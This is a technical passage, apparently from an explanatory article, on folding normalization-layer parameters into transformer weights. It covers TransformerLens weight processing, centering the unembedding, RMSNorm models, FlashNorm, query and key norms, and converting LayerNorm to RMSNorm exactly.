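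Centering both a writing row and a reading column is redundant when computing their product, because applying the projection P twice is the same as applying it once. Centering the writing weights matters mostly when an analyst studies output directions on their own, or adds up residual stream vectors before multiplying them by anything.

Nanda wrote that he had no idea why removing this dimension is useful and was not convinced that it is. His doubt fits Zhang and Sennrich's finding that a recurrent translation model did about as well with RMSNorm, which has no centering step, as with LayerNorm. The gain for an analyst is modest, since the all-ones direction is one of 768 in GPT-2 small, and the processed model still stores 768 coordinates per token, though only 767 can vary freely. A comment in the code of the folded normalization layer describes centering as deleting one direction of the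 stream and as equivalent to centering all the writing matrices, but TransformerLens keeps the subtraction in the layer anyway. Once the writing matrices are centered, that subtraction changes nothing, so researchers could later replace the layer with RMSNorm.

### When the writers have to stay as they are

The argument holds only if LayerNorm precedes every reader. Shifting the input to RMSNorm changes its output. For example, it turns (3, 1, −1, 1) into (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) and the centered vector (2, 0, −2, 0) into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). Centering the writers of an RMSNorm model would therefore change what its components receive, so TransformerLens prints a warning and skips step 2 for these models. It also skips the step for some of Nanda's older SoLU models, which have LayerNorm everywhere except before the unembedding, where a bug in his training code put an RMSNorm.

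TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows two more exceptions in the code of May 2026. OLMo 2 normalizes after its components, so the loader turns off both folding and writer centering. The second exception is shortformer models, which add a position vector directly to the input of W_Q and W_K, after the normalization layer, instead of adding it to the stream. If the gain moved into W_Q, it would multiply the position vector too. The vector's mean also reaches W_Q without passing through a LayerNorm, so it can affect the output. The loader also turns off centering of the unembedding for shortformer models, although the argument for that step doesn't depend on how a model represents position.

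### Centering the unembedding over the vocabulary

The center_unembed step relies on the softmax output staying the same when the same number is subtracted from every logit. The softmax gives token t the probability exp(l_t) / Σ_s exp(l_s), where l_t is its logit. Subtracting c from every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−c), which cancels. So the logits at each token position have one degree of freedom that does not affect the prediction.

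Each row of W_U has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and row i holds the effect of stream coordinate i on all the logits. Let m_i be the mean of row i, and let x̂ be the stream vector after centering and division by the scale. Subtracting m_i from row i, and the mean of b_U from b_U, lowers every logit by the same number:

c = x̂_1 m_1 + x̂_2 m_2 + ... + x̂_d m_d + mean(b_U)

The number c is the average of the original model's logits over the vocabulary at that position. Each logit in the processed model equals the original logit minus c, so the processed logits average zero.

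Here is a folded unembedding for a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with d = 4 and no bias:

| Stream coordinate | A | B | C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

For x̂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) the logits are (6, 2, 4), and their average is 4. Subtracting the row means changes the first row to (1, 0, −1) and the last to (0, 1, −1), and leaves the middle two unchanged. The new logits are (2, −2, 0). Both sets of logits give probabilities of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117.

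Step 1 already centered W_U along the other axis, so each token's column in the table sums to zero. Centering over the stream subtracts one number per token (50,257 in GPT-2 small). It leaves every logit unchanged and is valid only if LayerNorm comes before W_U. Centering over the vocabulary subtracts one number per stream coordinate (768 in GPT-2 small). It changes the logits but not the probabilities, and it also works after RMSNorm because it depends only on the softmax.

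The operations do not interfere with each other. The vector of row means, here (2, 0, 0, −2), is the average of the token columns. Each column sums to zero, so the average does too, and subtracting it from every column leaves their sums at zero.

Like folding, this step needs a separate copy of W_U in a model with tied embeddings. The newer loader in TransformerLens makes that copy before it changes any weights.

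After folding alone, a test of the processed weights can compare logits with the original model's, but after center_unembed it has to compare log-probabilities.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Centering over the vocabulary is mainly useful for direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into one term per component. Each term is the dot product of the component's output, divided by σ(x), with the token's column of W_U.

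Suppose the stream vector in the example is the sum of two component outputs, (1, 0, 0, −1) from a head and (0, −1, 1, 0) from an MLP. Their sum is (1, −1, 1, −1), which already has mean 0 and scale 1. The contributions to the three logits are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, before centering | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| MLP, before centering | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Head, after centering | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| MLP, after centering | 1 | −1 | 0 |

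With the uncentered matrix, the head seems to be responsible for 5 of the 6 points of token A's logit. But it also adds 3 points to B and 4 to C, and adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the softmax output. Centering shows that the two components have the same effect on the prediction. The stated reason for this step in TransformerLens is that components that add something to every logit then mislead analysts less.

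An analyst who looks only at the difference between two logits doesn't need to center the unembedding, because centering doesn't change that difference. The head adds 5 − 3 = 2 to the difference between A and B, and the MLP adds 1 − (−1) = 2. For single logits, the vocabulary mean is a reasonable but arbitrary reference point. It weights every token equally, including thousands that are never plausible in the context, and subtracting any other fixed vector from all columns of W_U would also leave the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean gives the equivalent matrix with the smallest norm.

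The TransformerLens function that returns a token's column of W_U comes with warnings that the column is misleading without folding and that, even with folding, its effect depends on the scale σ(x). The library therefore has a separate function that applies the recorded scale to component outputs. Centering W_U cannot replace folding or scaling.

### Capped logits

Vocabulary centering fails in a model that applies a nonlinear function to its logits before the softmax. Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of open-weight models, passes each logit through a soft cap. ML Notes' *Logit Soft-Capping* (2025) gives the formula as t · tanh(x/t), which keeps every logit between −t and t. Gemma 2 uses t = 30 for its final logits, so a logit l becomes 30 · tanh(l/30). This function is close to l for small logits and flattens out for large ones, with a slope of 1 at l = 0 and 0.07 at l = 60.

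If two tokens have logits 60 and 30, the cap turns them into 28.92 and 22.85, which differ by 6.07. Centering first would subtract the average, 45, to give 15 and −15, which the cap would turn into 13.86 and −13.86, a difference of 27.73. With a vocabulary of just these two tokens, the original model gives the first token odds of about 434 to 1, and the centered model gives it odds of about a trillion to 1. If the second token comes next, the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) is about 6.1 for the original model and 27.7 for the centered one.

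Centering causes only a small error when the logits are small. Logits of 3 and 1 differ by 1.990 after the cap, or by 1.999 if they are centered first. Centering also never changes which token has the highest logit, because tanh is an increasing function. A test that compares only the top predictions of the processed and original models would therefore pass, even for logits of 60 and 30.

TransformerLens handles this in its loading function. If a model's configuration has an output cap above zero and the user has left center_unembed on, the function prints a warning and turns the option off. The newer loader has the same check, with a comment explaining that tanh is not translation-invariant. In the January 2025 code, however, the function that does the processing, load_and_process_state_dict, lacks this check. Users can also reach it through process_weights_, which processes a model already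 in memory, such as one they trained themselves. There too, center_unembed is on by default, so users have to turn it off themselves for a model with capped logits.

An analyst of Gemma 2 can still center each component's logit contributions without changing the weights. The logits before the cap are a sum over components, so one can compute each component's contributions to all the tokens and subtract their mean. This gives an attribution for the logits before the cap, but the capped logits have no exact split into components.

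Gemma 2 also caps its attention scores. *Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2* (abetlen, 2024) added both caps to llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. Any argument that drops a constant from attention scores because a softmax follows, such as the previous section's argument about the key bias, would fail for a model with this cap. Folding is still safe because it leaves every score unchanged.

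### Moving the value biases into the output bias

As with βW_V in the previous section, the value bias b_V passes through a head's average unchanged. With a_1, a_2, ... for the attention weights, which sum to 1:

Σ_j a_j (x̂_j W_V + b_V) = Σ_j a_j x̂_j W_V + b_V

The head therefore writes b_V W_O to the stream at every position, whatever it attends to. Suppose a head has a single value dimension, b_V = 2, and values of 1 and 3 at two positions. The bias raises these values to 3 and 5. With attention weights 0.7 and 0.3, the head averages them to 3.6, which is 1.6 plus the bias. With weights 0.2 and 0.8, it gets 4.6, which is 2.6 plus the bias.

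Since the outputs of all heads in a layer add up, it makes no difference which head a constant belongs to. Step 4 collects these constants in the layer's output bias and sets the value biases to zero:

b_O,new = b_O + Σ_h b_V,h W_O,h,  b_V,new = 0

The new b_O is centered because step 2 has already centered the rows of W_O, so every b_V W_O sums to zero over the stream coordinates. In some models, several heads share one set of keys and values, and therefore one b_V. Each head still has its own W_O, so the code repeats the shared b_V once for each head before multiplying by W_O.

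Folding adds βW_V to b_V, where β is the bias of the attention norm, and step 4 carries this contribution into b_O. This can change the output bias even in a model without value biases. GPT-Neo, for example, has no query, key or value biases, and TransformerLens creates zero vectors to hold the contribution from β. The query and key biases stay where they are because they enter the attention scores before the softmax and their effect depends on the input.

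After this step, a head's output contains only the part that varies with the text, which is useful for attribution. The step can also change the result of a common experiment that replaces a head's output with zero to see how much the model depends on that head. In the raw model, this removes the constant b_V W_O, but in the processed model the constant is in b_O and remains in the stream. The results can therefore differ even though the intact models compute the same function. Replacing the output with its average over many texts avoids the discrepancy, since the average includes the constant.

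### Refactoring the attention matrices

Step 5 deals with a different kind of arbitrariness. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021, a head's four matrices, leaving biases aside, affect the network only through two products: W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines the attention scores, and W_V W_O, which determines what the head moves from one position to another. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves the head's output unchanged, as does inserting any invertible d_head × d_head matrix and its inverse between them. The size of W_V alone, or the meaning of one of the head's value dimensions, is therefore arbitrary.

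The option refactor_factored_attn_matrices picks one particular pair with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as U S Vᵀ. U and V have columns of length 1 at right angles to each other, and S is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers, the singular values. From the decomposition of W_V W_O, the code sets

W_V = U S,  W_O = Vᵀ

The new W_O preserves length, so a head's averaged value vector is as long as the vector the head writes to the stream. For the attention scores, the code decomposes W_Q W_Kᵀ and divides the singular values evenly:

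W_Q = U √S,  W_K = V √S

Column n of W_Q then has the same length as column n of W_K. The TransformerLens documentation justifies the even split by the lack of an obvious asymmetry between queries and keys.

The code moves the value bias b_V into b_O, as in step 4. It treats each query and key bias as an extra row of its weight matrix, as if the stream had an extra coordinate that always equals 1. It runs the decomposition on these enlarged matrices, then splits off the last row as the new bias. The columns of the enlarged matrices are therefore at right angles, but those of W_Q and W_K may not be once that row is removed.

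Models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, cannot use this step. The rotation comes between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so the product differs for each distance between two tokens, and no single decomposition covers them all. TransformerLens raises an error before it changes anything, so users cannot refactor W_V and W_O either, although the rotation does not affect them. The step is off by default, and TransformerLens describes it as experimental, slow, and relevant only to research on the factored matrices themselves.

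## 2023 to 2024: RMSNorm models and normalization in new positions

The default loading steps of 2022 suit GPT-2, which has a LayerNorm before every component and no other norms. Meta's Llama models, first released in 2023, have an RMSNorm in the same places, and most open language models since then have copied this design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Mistral and Qwen among the RMSNorm models. Some model families have also added norms in new positions, on the output of a component or on the queries and keys inside attention. Folding takes fewer steps with RMSNorm, but it may not be possible to fold all the parameters of a norm in one of these new positions into the weight matrices.

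### Folding only the gain

RMSNorm has no bias β and subtracts no mean. For a component with reading weights W and bias b,

RMSNorm(x)W + b = (1/σ(x)) · x · diag(γ)W + b

so the folding formulas shrink to

W_eff = diag(γ)W,  b_eff = b

RMSNorm lacks the projection P, which centers the reading weights of a LayerNorm model. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares the two normalizations with gain and bias absorbed into the next component. P is then the only difference between them, since LayerNorm rescales xP to length √d and RMSNorm rescales x to that length.

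The neuron from the 2021 section shows what goes wrong if an analyst centers anyway. It has x = (3, 1, −1, 1), γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and w = (1, 2, −1, 0). The squared entries of x average 3, so the RMSNorm scale is √3 ≈ 1.732. The folded column is (2, 2, −0.5, 0), and its dot product with x is 8.5.

| Calculation | Dot product | Scale | Weight term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with γ in the normalization layer | 8.5 | √3 | 4.907 |
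| Gain folded | 8.5 | √3 | 4.907 |
| Gain folded, then reading weights centered (wrong) | 5 | √3 | 2.887 |
| Gain folded, and x centered before the norm (wrong) | 5 | √2 | 3.536 |

The coordinates of x sum to 4 and the folded weights average 0.875, so the all-ones direction contributes 4 · 0.875 = 3.5 of the 8.5. RMSNorm passes this contribution on to the neuron. Centering either the weights or x removes it, but centering x also shrinks the scale, which gives 3.536, the value the neuron would receive if the model had a LayerNorm.

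In an RMSNorm model, x/σ(x) can point in any direction, so folding the gain produces the only set of reading weights that computes the neuron's input. In a LayerNorm model, the folded weights can still vary along the all-ones direction without changing that input, until centering fixes them. Because RMSNorm's remaining division depends only on the length of x, any rotation of the stream and its matrices leaves the model's behavior unchanged, including rotations that move the all-ones direction. OLMo 1's LayerNorm has no learned parameters to fold, but its reading weights can still be centered.

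*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), a mathematical study of how sharply attention outputs respond to changes in the input, also absorbs γ into the query, key and value matrices. This leaves a projection onto a sphere followed by attention with different parameters. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) merges γ into the next linear layer to reduce the memory needed for training.

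Centering the unembedding over the vocabulary remains valid because it relies on the softmax, not the norm. This again fails for models with capped logits, such as Gemma 2.

In TransformerLens, one function folds both kinds of norm. Its two switches, `fold_biases` and `center_weights`, are on by default. According to the documentation, both should be off for RMSNorm. Someone who calls the function directly on a Llama model and forgets to turn off `center_weights` would get the 2.887 shown in the table. When a user loads an RMSNorm model with folding on, TransformerLens replaces each norm before attention, the MLP and the unembedding with one that only divides. It skips folding if the model has another type of normalization or a mixture of experts, or if the checkpoint contains no gains, which suggests that someone has already folded it.

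The serving program vLLM has a companion library for compressing models. One of its functions fuses a norm's gain into the linear layers after it, and another shifts each embedding to mean zero. Fusing the gain preserves the model's output with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, but shifting the embeddings preserves it only with LayerNorm.

### FlashNorm: the same merge for faster inference

*Flash normalization* (Graef, Clapp and Wasielewski, July 2024) proposed folding RMSNorm gains to make language models run faster. The April 2026 version, *FlashNorm* (Graef, Makraduli and colleagues), contains proofs and GPU measurements. The method makes two changes to an RMSNorm followed by a linear layer.

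The "weightless" change is gain folding, W_eff = diag(γ)W. The "deferred" change moves the division to the other side of the matrix multiplication:

(x/σ(x)) W_eff = (x W_eff)/σ(x)

In the example, the processor can compute x · w_eff = 8.5 and σ(x) = √3 at the same time and divide at the end. In the usual order, the matrix multiplication has to wait for the normalized vector. Graef and colleagues count cycles for an idealized processor with separate units for matrix and vector operations. For a stream vector of 512 numbers and a processor width of 128, computing the scale and dividing by it take 8 cycles and the matrix multiplication takes 16, for a total of 24. Deferring the division reduces the total to 17.

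A bias limits how long the division can be deferred, but it doesn't prevent folding. With b = 0.5, the neuron's input is 8.5/√3 + 0.5 = 5.407, whereas dividing after adding the bias would give 9/√3 = 5.196. The program must therefore divide before adding b, but the two units can still work in parallel. In a ReLU MLP without biases, the division can wait until the MLP's output, because ReLU(sx) = s · ReLU(x) for any positive s.

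The measured gains varied with matrix size and the number of tokens processed at once. On an NVIDIA T4 GPU, with a matrix the size of those in the small model SmolLM2-135M, normalizing and projecting 4,096 tokens took 0.704 milliseconds in the usual order and 0.468 with FlashNorm, about a third less. At the size of Llama-7B, the saving was 14%. For a single token, as when a model generates text one token at a time, there was no saving on this GPU, and the program fell back to the usual order.

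These figures cover only the norm and the projection after it. Graef and colleagues estimate that perfect overlap would save at most about 5 of the 60 milliseconds that SmolLM2 needs for 4,096 tokens. When they removed RMSNorm entirely from OpenELM-270M on a laptop, throughput rose only from 204 to 225 tokens per second. On an H100 GPU, their kernel (a GPU program) that fuses the norm and projection was faster than an optimized baseline in 10 of 18 configurations and slower in the other 8. It was slower at every Llama-3.1-8B size, by 20% to 66%. They attribute the slowdowns to their matrix-multiplication code. PyTorch engineers report that fusing a normalization kernel with a matrix multiplication can hide up to 90% of the norm's running time.

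Little of the speedup comes from folding, because deferral works with the original γ and W. Graef and colleagues describe the saving from removing the gain multiplication as small but always positive. Folding mainly gives engineers a simpler model with fewer parameter tensors, which is close to what interpretability researchers want from it.

Their accuracy tests give analysts a practical check on folding. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the wikitext benchmark went from 8.0668 to 8.0672 after folding, and accuracy on the MMLU exam questions went from 65.56% to 65.62%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the original and folded models generated identical text when they always output the most likely token. In 16-bit arithmetic, the folded weights round differently, so when two tokens are nearly tied the folded model may output the other one, and the texts diverge from there.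 A difference in generated text at low precision therefore does not prove a folding error.

OpenMachine, the company behind FlashNorm, also distributes folded checkpoints. *Qwen3 8B FlashNorm* and *Llama 3.1 8B FlashNorm* describe the merge as W diag(g), which is diag(γ)W in row-vector notation.

*LLM Inference Acceleration via Efficient Operation Fusion* applies the idea to LayerNorm as well. In this 2025 paper, the matrix unit computes x · P diag(γ)W, the folded and centered form from 2021, while another unit computes the scale.

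### Four positions for a norm

Folding works this cleanly only when the norm comes directly before the reading weights. Writing N for a normalization layer and f for an attention block or MLP, the main layouts are:

| Position of the norm | Update of the stream | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| On the input | x + f(N(x)) | GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 |
| On the input and the output | x + N(f(N(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Pangu |
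| On the output only | x + N(f(x)) | OLMo 2 |
| On the whole stream | N(x + f(x)) | original transformer, BERT, RoBERTa |

Norms on queries and keys can accompany any of these layouts. Qwen3, OpenELM, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 have them.

### Norms on a component's output

In Gemma 2, every attention block and MLP has an RMSNorm on its input and a second one on its output. The input norm's gain folds into the reading weights exactly as in Llama. The output norm looks like the mirror image, with a gain that one could fold into the writing weights, but the order of operations prevents this. If y is the component's output before the norm, the stream receives

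(y/σ(y)) ⊙ γ_out

The network computes σ(y) before it applies the gain. If γ_out moves into W_O, the norm receives y ⊙ γ_out and divides by σ(y ⊙ γ_out) instead of σ(y).

Let γ_out = (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and y = (3, 1, −1, 1), so that σ(y) = √3. The correct update is (6, 1, −0.5, 1)/√3 = (3.464, 0.577, −0.289, 0.577), which has length 3.57. If the gain is moved into W_O, the norm divides (6, 1, −0.5, 1) by its own root mean square, 3.092. The update becomes (1.940, 0.323, −0.162, 0.323), which has the right direction but a length of only 2. For y = (1, −1, 3, 1), the correct length is 1.66, but the altered model again gives 2, which is too long, so no single constant factor can correct both updates.

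The gain still determines the direction in which the component writes. With z for the component's inner activations (a head's averaged values, or an MLP's neurons) and no output bias, the update is

z W_O diag(γ_out) / σ(z W_O)

An analyst should therefore use W_O diag(γ_out) as the effective writing matrix, or W_out diag(γ_out) for an MLP, and compute the normalization scale from the raw matrix's output. Here the gain multiplies columns, one for each stream coordinate. A neuron whose raw output row is (1, 2, −1, 0) might write along (2, 2, −0.5, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the raw row. Any study that compares a neuron's output direction with the token vectors in W_U needs this correction, as well as the usual folding of the final norm's gain into W_U.

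The size of W_O, however, means nothing by itself in such a model. *DyLLM* (2026), a paper on faster inference, proves that multiplying the input of an output projection by a positive number does not change the result if an RMSNorm follows. The same proof covers multiplying the projection itself, so doubling W_O in every head of a layer has no effect, and one cannot compare layers by the lengths of their raw writing weights. The RMSNorm also computes a single scale from the sum of the heads' outputs, so a head that writes a large vector makes the other heads' contributions smaller.

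Engineers have had to approximate to remove an output norm. Huawei's Pangu models have norms on both sides of each component. *Pangu Light* (2025) replaces the output norm's input-dependent scale with an average, multiplies that average into the gain, and merges the resulting constant into the output projection. The merged constant adds no computation at inference, but the layer no longer computes the same function, since every text gets the same scale. Baroni and colleagues made the same replacement in GPT-2 and needed further training to keep the model working.

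OLMo 2 has output norms and no input norms. Its weights read directly from the residual stream, so the raw matrices are already the effective ones. The gain of the final RMSNorm could be folded into W_U as usual, but TransformerLens turns folding off for the whole model. Users who project OLMo 2's residual stream onto the vocabulary with W_U therefore have to apply the final gain themselves.

### The original post-norm layout

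BERT keeps the post-norm layout of the original transformer, which normalizes the sum of the stream and a component's output. *How Smooth Is Attention?* points out that every component's input is normalized in both the pre-norm and post-norm layouts, although the two are not equivalent. In post-norm, the next component takes the normalized vector as input, and the same vector also continues along the stream to be added to that component's output. Folding γ and β into the next component's reading weights accounts for them only in its input. No weight matrix lies along the stream to absorb them there, so deleting them from the norm would change the model.

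Folded weights are still useful for interpreting a BERT model, as long as the analyst does not change the network itself. The matrix P diag(γ)W_in, which has the same formula as in GPT-2, shows what an MLP neuron responds to in the sum before normalization.

Because each norm acts on the whole stream, a component's output also changes direction as it passes through later norms. Suppose a component writes (2, 0, −2, 0) and the stream passes through two LayerNorms, both with the gain (2, 1, 0.5, 1). If we leave out the division by the scale, the first norm turns the vector into (4, 0, −1, 0). The second centers this to (3.25, −0.75, −1.75, −0.75) and multiplies by the gain, which gives (6.5, −0.75, −0.875, −0.75). The first and third coordinates were equal in size at the start, but the first is now more than seven times as large as the third. In GPT-2, the same vector would stay (2, 0, −2,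 0) in the stream up to the final norm. A BERT component therefore has a different effective output direction for each later layer that takes it as input. This is one reason Kobayashi and colleagues, in their work on BERT, split the output of each LayerNorm into terms instead of rewriting the weights.

One step of the 2022 recipe still works, which is subtracting the mean from each row of W_O and W_out. This doesn't change the model's output because every component's output goes directly into a sum that a LayerNorm then centers. The main TransformerLens class does not accept BERT models, and its loader raises an error that directs the user to a separate class for encoders.

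### Norms on queries and keys

A transformer can also normalize the queries and keys after computing them. The usual reason, given in *IMU-1*, a 2026 report on training small language models, is that queries and keys can grow without limit during training, and the softmax then puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens. The model in that report divides each query and key by its root mean square to prevent this. Google's Gemma 3 uses such norms in place of Gemma 2's cap on attention scores, according to the documentation of FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels.

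*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) writes out the common form. In the notation used here, with q for the raw query, the head uses

q̂ = (q/σ(q)) ⊙ γ_q

and computes k̂ from the key in the same way, with its own gain γ_k. The attention score is q̂ · k̂ divided by √d_head. As on a component's output, the network computes σ(q) from the raw query before it applies the gain.

Two kinds of gain are now involved in attention. The gain of the input norm, which acts on the stream, folds into W_Q, W_K and W_V as before, because it comes before those matrices. The inner gains γ_q and γ_k come after a division that follows the matrices, so they cannot move into W_Q and W_K, for the reason that γ_out cannot move into W_O. They do affect which queries match which keys. In a model without rotary position embeddings, the score is proportional to

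x W_Q diag(γ_q) diag(γ_k) W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ

where x and x′ are the stream vectors at the two positions and the input norm's gain is already inside W_Q and W_K. Only the product of the two inner gains matters, and it belongs between the two matrices. W_Q W_Kᵀ alone, which Elhage and colleagues treated as a complete description of what a head attends to, is no longer enough.

The inner norms also cancel the input norm's scale for queries and keys. Dividing x by σ(x) divides the query by the same factor, and dividing by σ(q) then cancels that factor exactly, as long as W_Q has no bias and ε is negligible. The length of the raw key therefore replaces the scale at each key's position, which can reorder the attention of a GPT-2 head. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes this as a drawback, because the head loses most of the information in a token's magnitude along with the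 unwanted growth.

The values usually have no norm, so the division before W_V has to remain. Gemma 4 normalizes the values as well. In a later abstract of the FlashNorm paper, Graef and colleagues conclude that the norm before attention is then redundant and can be removed once its gain is folded. They draw the same conclusion for DeepSeek-V2 and Mistral Small 4, which compress the stream into a short vector inside attention and then normalize that vector. OpenMachine's *gemma 4 E2B FlashNorm* is a published example of the folding step. It merges the input gains into the query, key and value projections and the gains before the MLP into its input and gate matrices, then sets those gains to one. In 32-bit arithmetic, folding changed the logits by at most 0.00056.

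*SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a headwise norm, which computes one scale for each head, from a layerwise norm, which computes a single scale over the queries of all heads in a layer. In the layerwise version, a head with a very long query shrinks the queries of the other heads, so one cannot compute a head's attention pattern from its own weights and the residual stream alone.

Some models apply LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm to queries and keys. LayerNorm centers each query over its d_head coordinates. One can fold this step backwards into W_Q by subtracting each row's mean over those coordinates from that row, and doing the same to the query bias if there is one. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that any attention layer with LayerNorm on queries and keys has an RMSNorm counterpart that gives the same output.

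### Rotary position embeddings and the inner gains

Most models with query and key norms also use rotary position embeddings. Raschka's teaching code for language models multiplies by W_Q, normalizes, then rotates. The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates and comes between γ_q and γ_k, so the two gains no longer combine into one product.

Applying the gain before or after the rotation gives the same result for every angle only if the two gains in the pair are equal. For example, with the pair (1, 1), gains of (2, 1) and a 90° rotation, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a), applying the gain first gives (2, 1) and then (−1, 2), while rotating first gives (−1, 1) and then (−2, 1). *IMU-1* avoids the problem by replacing the two gain vectors with one learned number that scales the whole score. This number can be applied before or after any rotation, and it acts like a temperature on the softmax.

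Graef and colleagues merge the inner gains into the rotation instead. Rotating a pair (a, b) gives the first coordinate a cos θ − b sin θ, which becomes γ_1 a cos θ − γ_2 b sin θ with gains, so one can multiply the gains into the stored tables of cosines and sines. This is efficient if all heads in a layer have the same gains, as they do in Gemma 3 and OpenELM, because the heads can still share those tables. The merge removes the gains as separate parameters, but it moves them into the position encoding and leaves W_Q unchanged. To see what a head matches at each distance between two tokens, an analyst has to insert the gains and the rotation for that distance between W_Q and W_Kᵀ.

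## 2023 to 2026: when LayerNorm can be exchanged for RMSNorm exactly

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ in one step, the subtraction of the mean. When the coordinates of x already average zero, that subtraction changes nothing, and their standard deviation equals their root mean square. The two layers then give identical outputs, even with the constant ε included. The default loading steps of 2022 make this true for GPT-2. They center W_E, W_pos, W_O, W_out and the output biases, so every vector added to the stream has zero mean, and so does the sum. One can then replace each LayerNorm with an RMSNorm without changing the network's output. The gain can stay in the new layer, but the usual RMSNorm code has no bias, so β must first move into the biases of the weights that read the layer's output.

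Most of the work on this exchange aims at speed, since RMSNorm needs fewer operations per token.

### Pre-norm transformers

*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general result, for transformers with a LayerNorm before every component and before the output. The conversion centers the vector that starts the stream, centers the output matrix and bias of every attention block and MLP, and replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream has zero mean at every layer if and only if the starting vector and every output do. The starting vector is a sum of embeddings, so centering the embedding tables once in advance is enough to center it, and the converted model does no extra work at inference.

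A second conversion removes a coordinate. If d numbers sum to zero, the last one is minus the sum of the others, so the model need not store it. The "compressed" norm computes the scale from the remaining d − 1 coordinates:

σ(x) = √((Σ x_i² + (Σ x_i)²)/d + ε), with both sums over i = 1, ..., d − 1

The compressed form also changes the reading weights by subtracting the last row of the matrix from every row. For the four-dimensional neuron used earlier, the folded and centered weights are (1.125, 1.125, −1.375, −0.875), and subtracting the last entry gives (2, 2, −0.5, 0). The centered stream vector (2, 0, −2, 0) shrinks to (2, 0, −2), and the product is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, as before. The compressed form is poorly suited to studying directions because it doesn't preserve angles. For example, the vectors (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are perpendicular, but without their last coordinates their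 dot product is 1. The form is also often awkward for hardware because GPUs handle odd widths badly, and Jiang and colleagues had to pad the vectors with a zero in some cases.

Jiang and colleagues measured speed on an A100 GPU with dummy data and untrained copies of the image model ViT and GPT-3. Switching to RMSNorm cut ViT's inference time by 3.0% on average over 36 combinations of model size and batch size, and cut that of small GPT-3 models by up to 10%. In GPT-3 XL and larger models, however, normalization took less than 1% of the inference time, so a faster norm can save little. Converting a trained ViT-H/14 did not change its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. They also warn that the equivalence is exact only without rounding error. With low-precision numbers, the mean of a sum can differ slightly from the sum of the means, so the stream's mean drifts slightly from zero.

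After the conversion, the gain folds into the reading weights just as in a Llama model, so Graef and colleagues' FlashNorm method also applies to a converted GPT-2.

### The column-centered constraint

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, asked the same question about arbitrary networks. They start with a single linear layer followed by a LayerNorm. In row-vector notation the layer computes h = xW, where W has one row per input and one column per output. If every row of W sums to zero, h has zero mean for every x, because h is a weighted sum of the rows. Guo and colleagues call this the column-centered constraint because they use column vectors, which turns the rows of W into columns. A bias counts as one more row, with an input that always equals 1, so it must also sum to zero.

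For a trained network, a single edit enforces the constraint, namely replacing W with WP, where P is again the projection that removes the mean. This is the centering of writing weights from 2022. Training needs more care because each update could break the constraint. Guo and colleagues therefore keep W as the trainable matrix and use a second matrix V in the computation:

V = WP,  ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂V)P

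Here L is the loss. The second equation follows from the first by the chain rule. If the gradient for one row of V is (4, 0, 0, 0), the gradient for that row of W is (3, −1, −1, −1). A LayerNorm model gives W the same gradient, because the subtraction in the LayerNorm projects the gradient during backpropagation. If the starting weights are also equal, the optimizer updates W identically in both models.

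Keeping W as the trainable matrix matters with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, against the sign of its gradient. For the gradient (3, −1, −1, −1), the step is (−η, η, η, η), which sums to 2η and would break the constraint if applied directly to V. The step can safely be applied to W because the next multiplication by P removes the mean.

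Guo and colleagues checked this on a six-layer MLP of width 256, trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a fixed random seed. After training, the weights of the two versions differed by less than 10⁻⁵.

Centering weights during training also takes compute, but only once per update, whereas LayerNorm centers a vector for every token. Guo and colleagues estimate that centering the weights takes less compute when batch size times sequence length exceeds the number of inputs to the matrix. W_out in GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs, so the batch would need more than 3,072 tokens.

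### Searching a network for foldable LayerNorms

Guo and colleagues call a LayerNorm *foldable* if some setting of the parameters before it makes LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output on every input. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy this definition, so they consider only settings that result from centering weights in the way above, which preserves the model's function. "Folding" here means moving the subtraction of the mean backwards into the writing weights. The gain and bias still fold forwards, and the division by σ(x) remains.

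To decide whether a particular LayerNorm is foldable, the search starts at its input and walks back through the network. What it does next depends on the operation it meets:

| Operation | Action |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, including convolutions and recurrent layers | mark the layer for centering and end this branch |
| Multiplication by a single number | continue to the operation's input |
| Sum | continue to every term |
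| Operation whose output always has zero mean | end this branch, with nothing to center |
| Anything else, such as ReLU, softmax or concatenation | the LayerNorm is not foldable |

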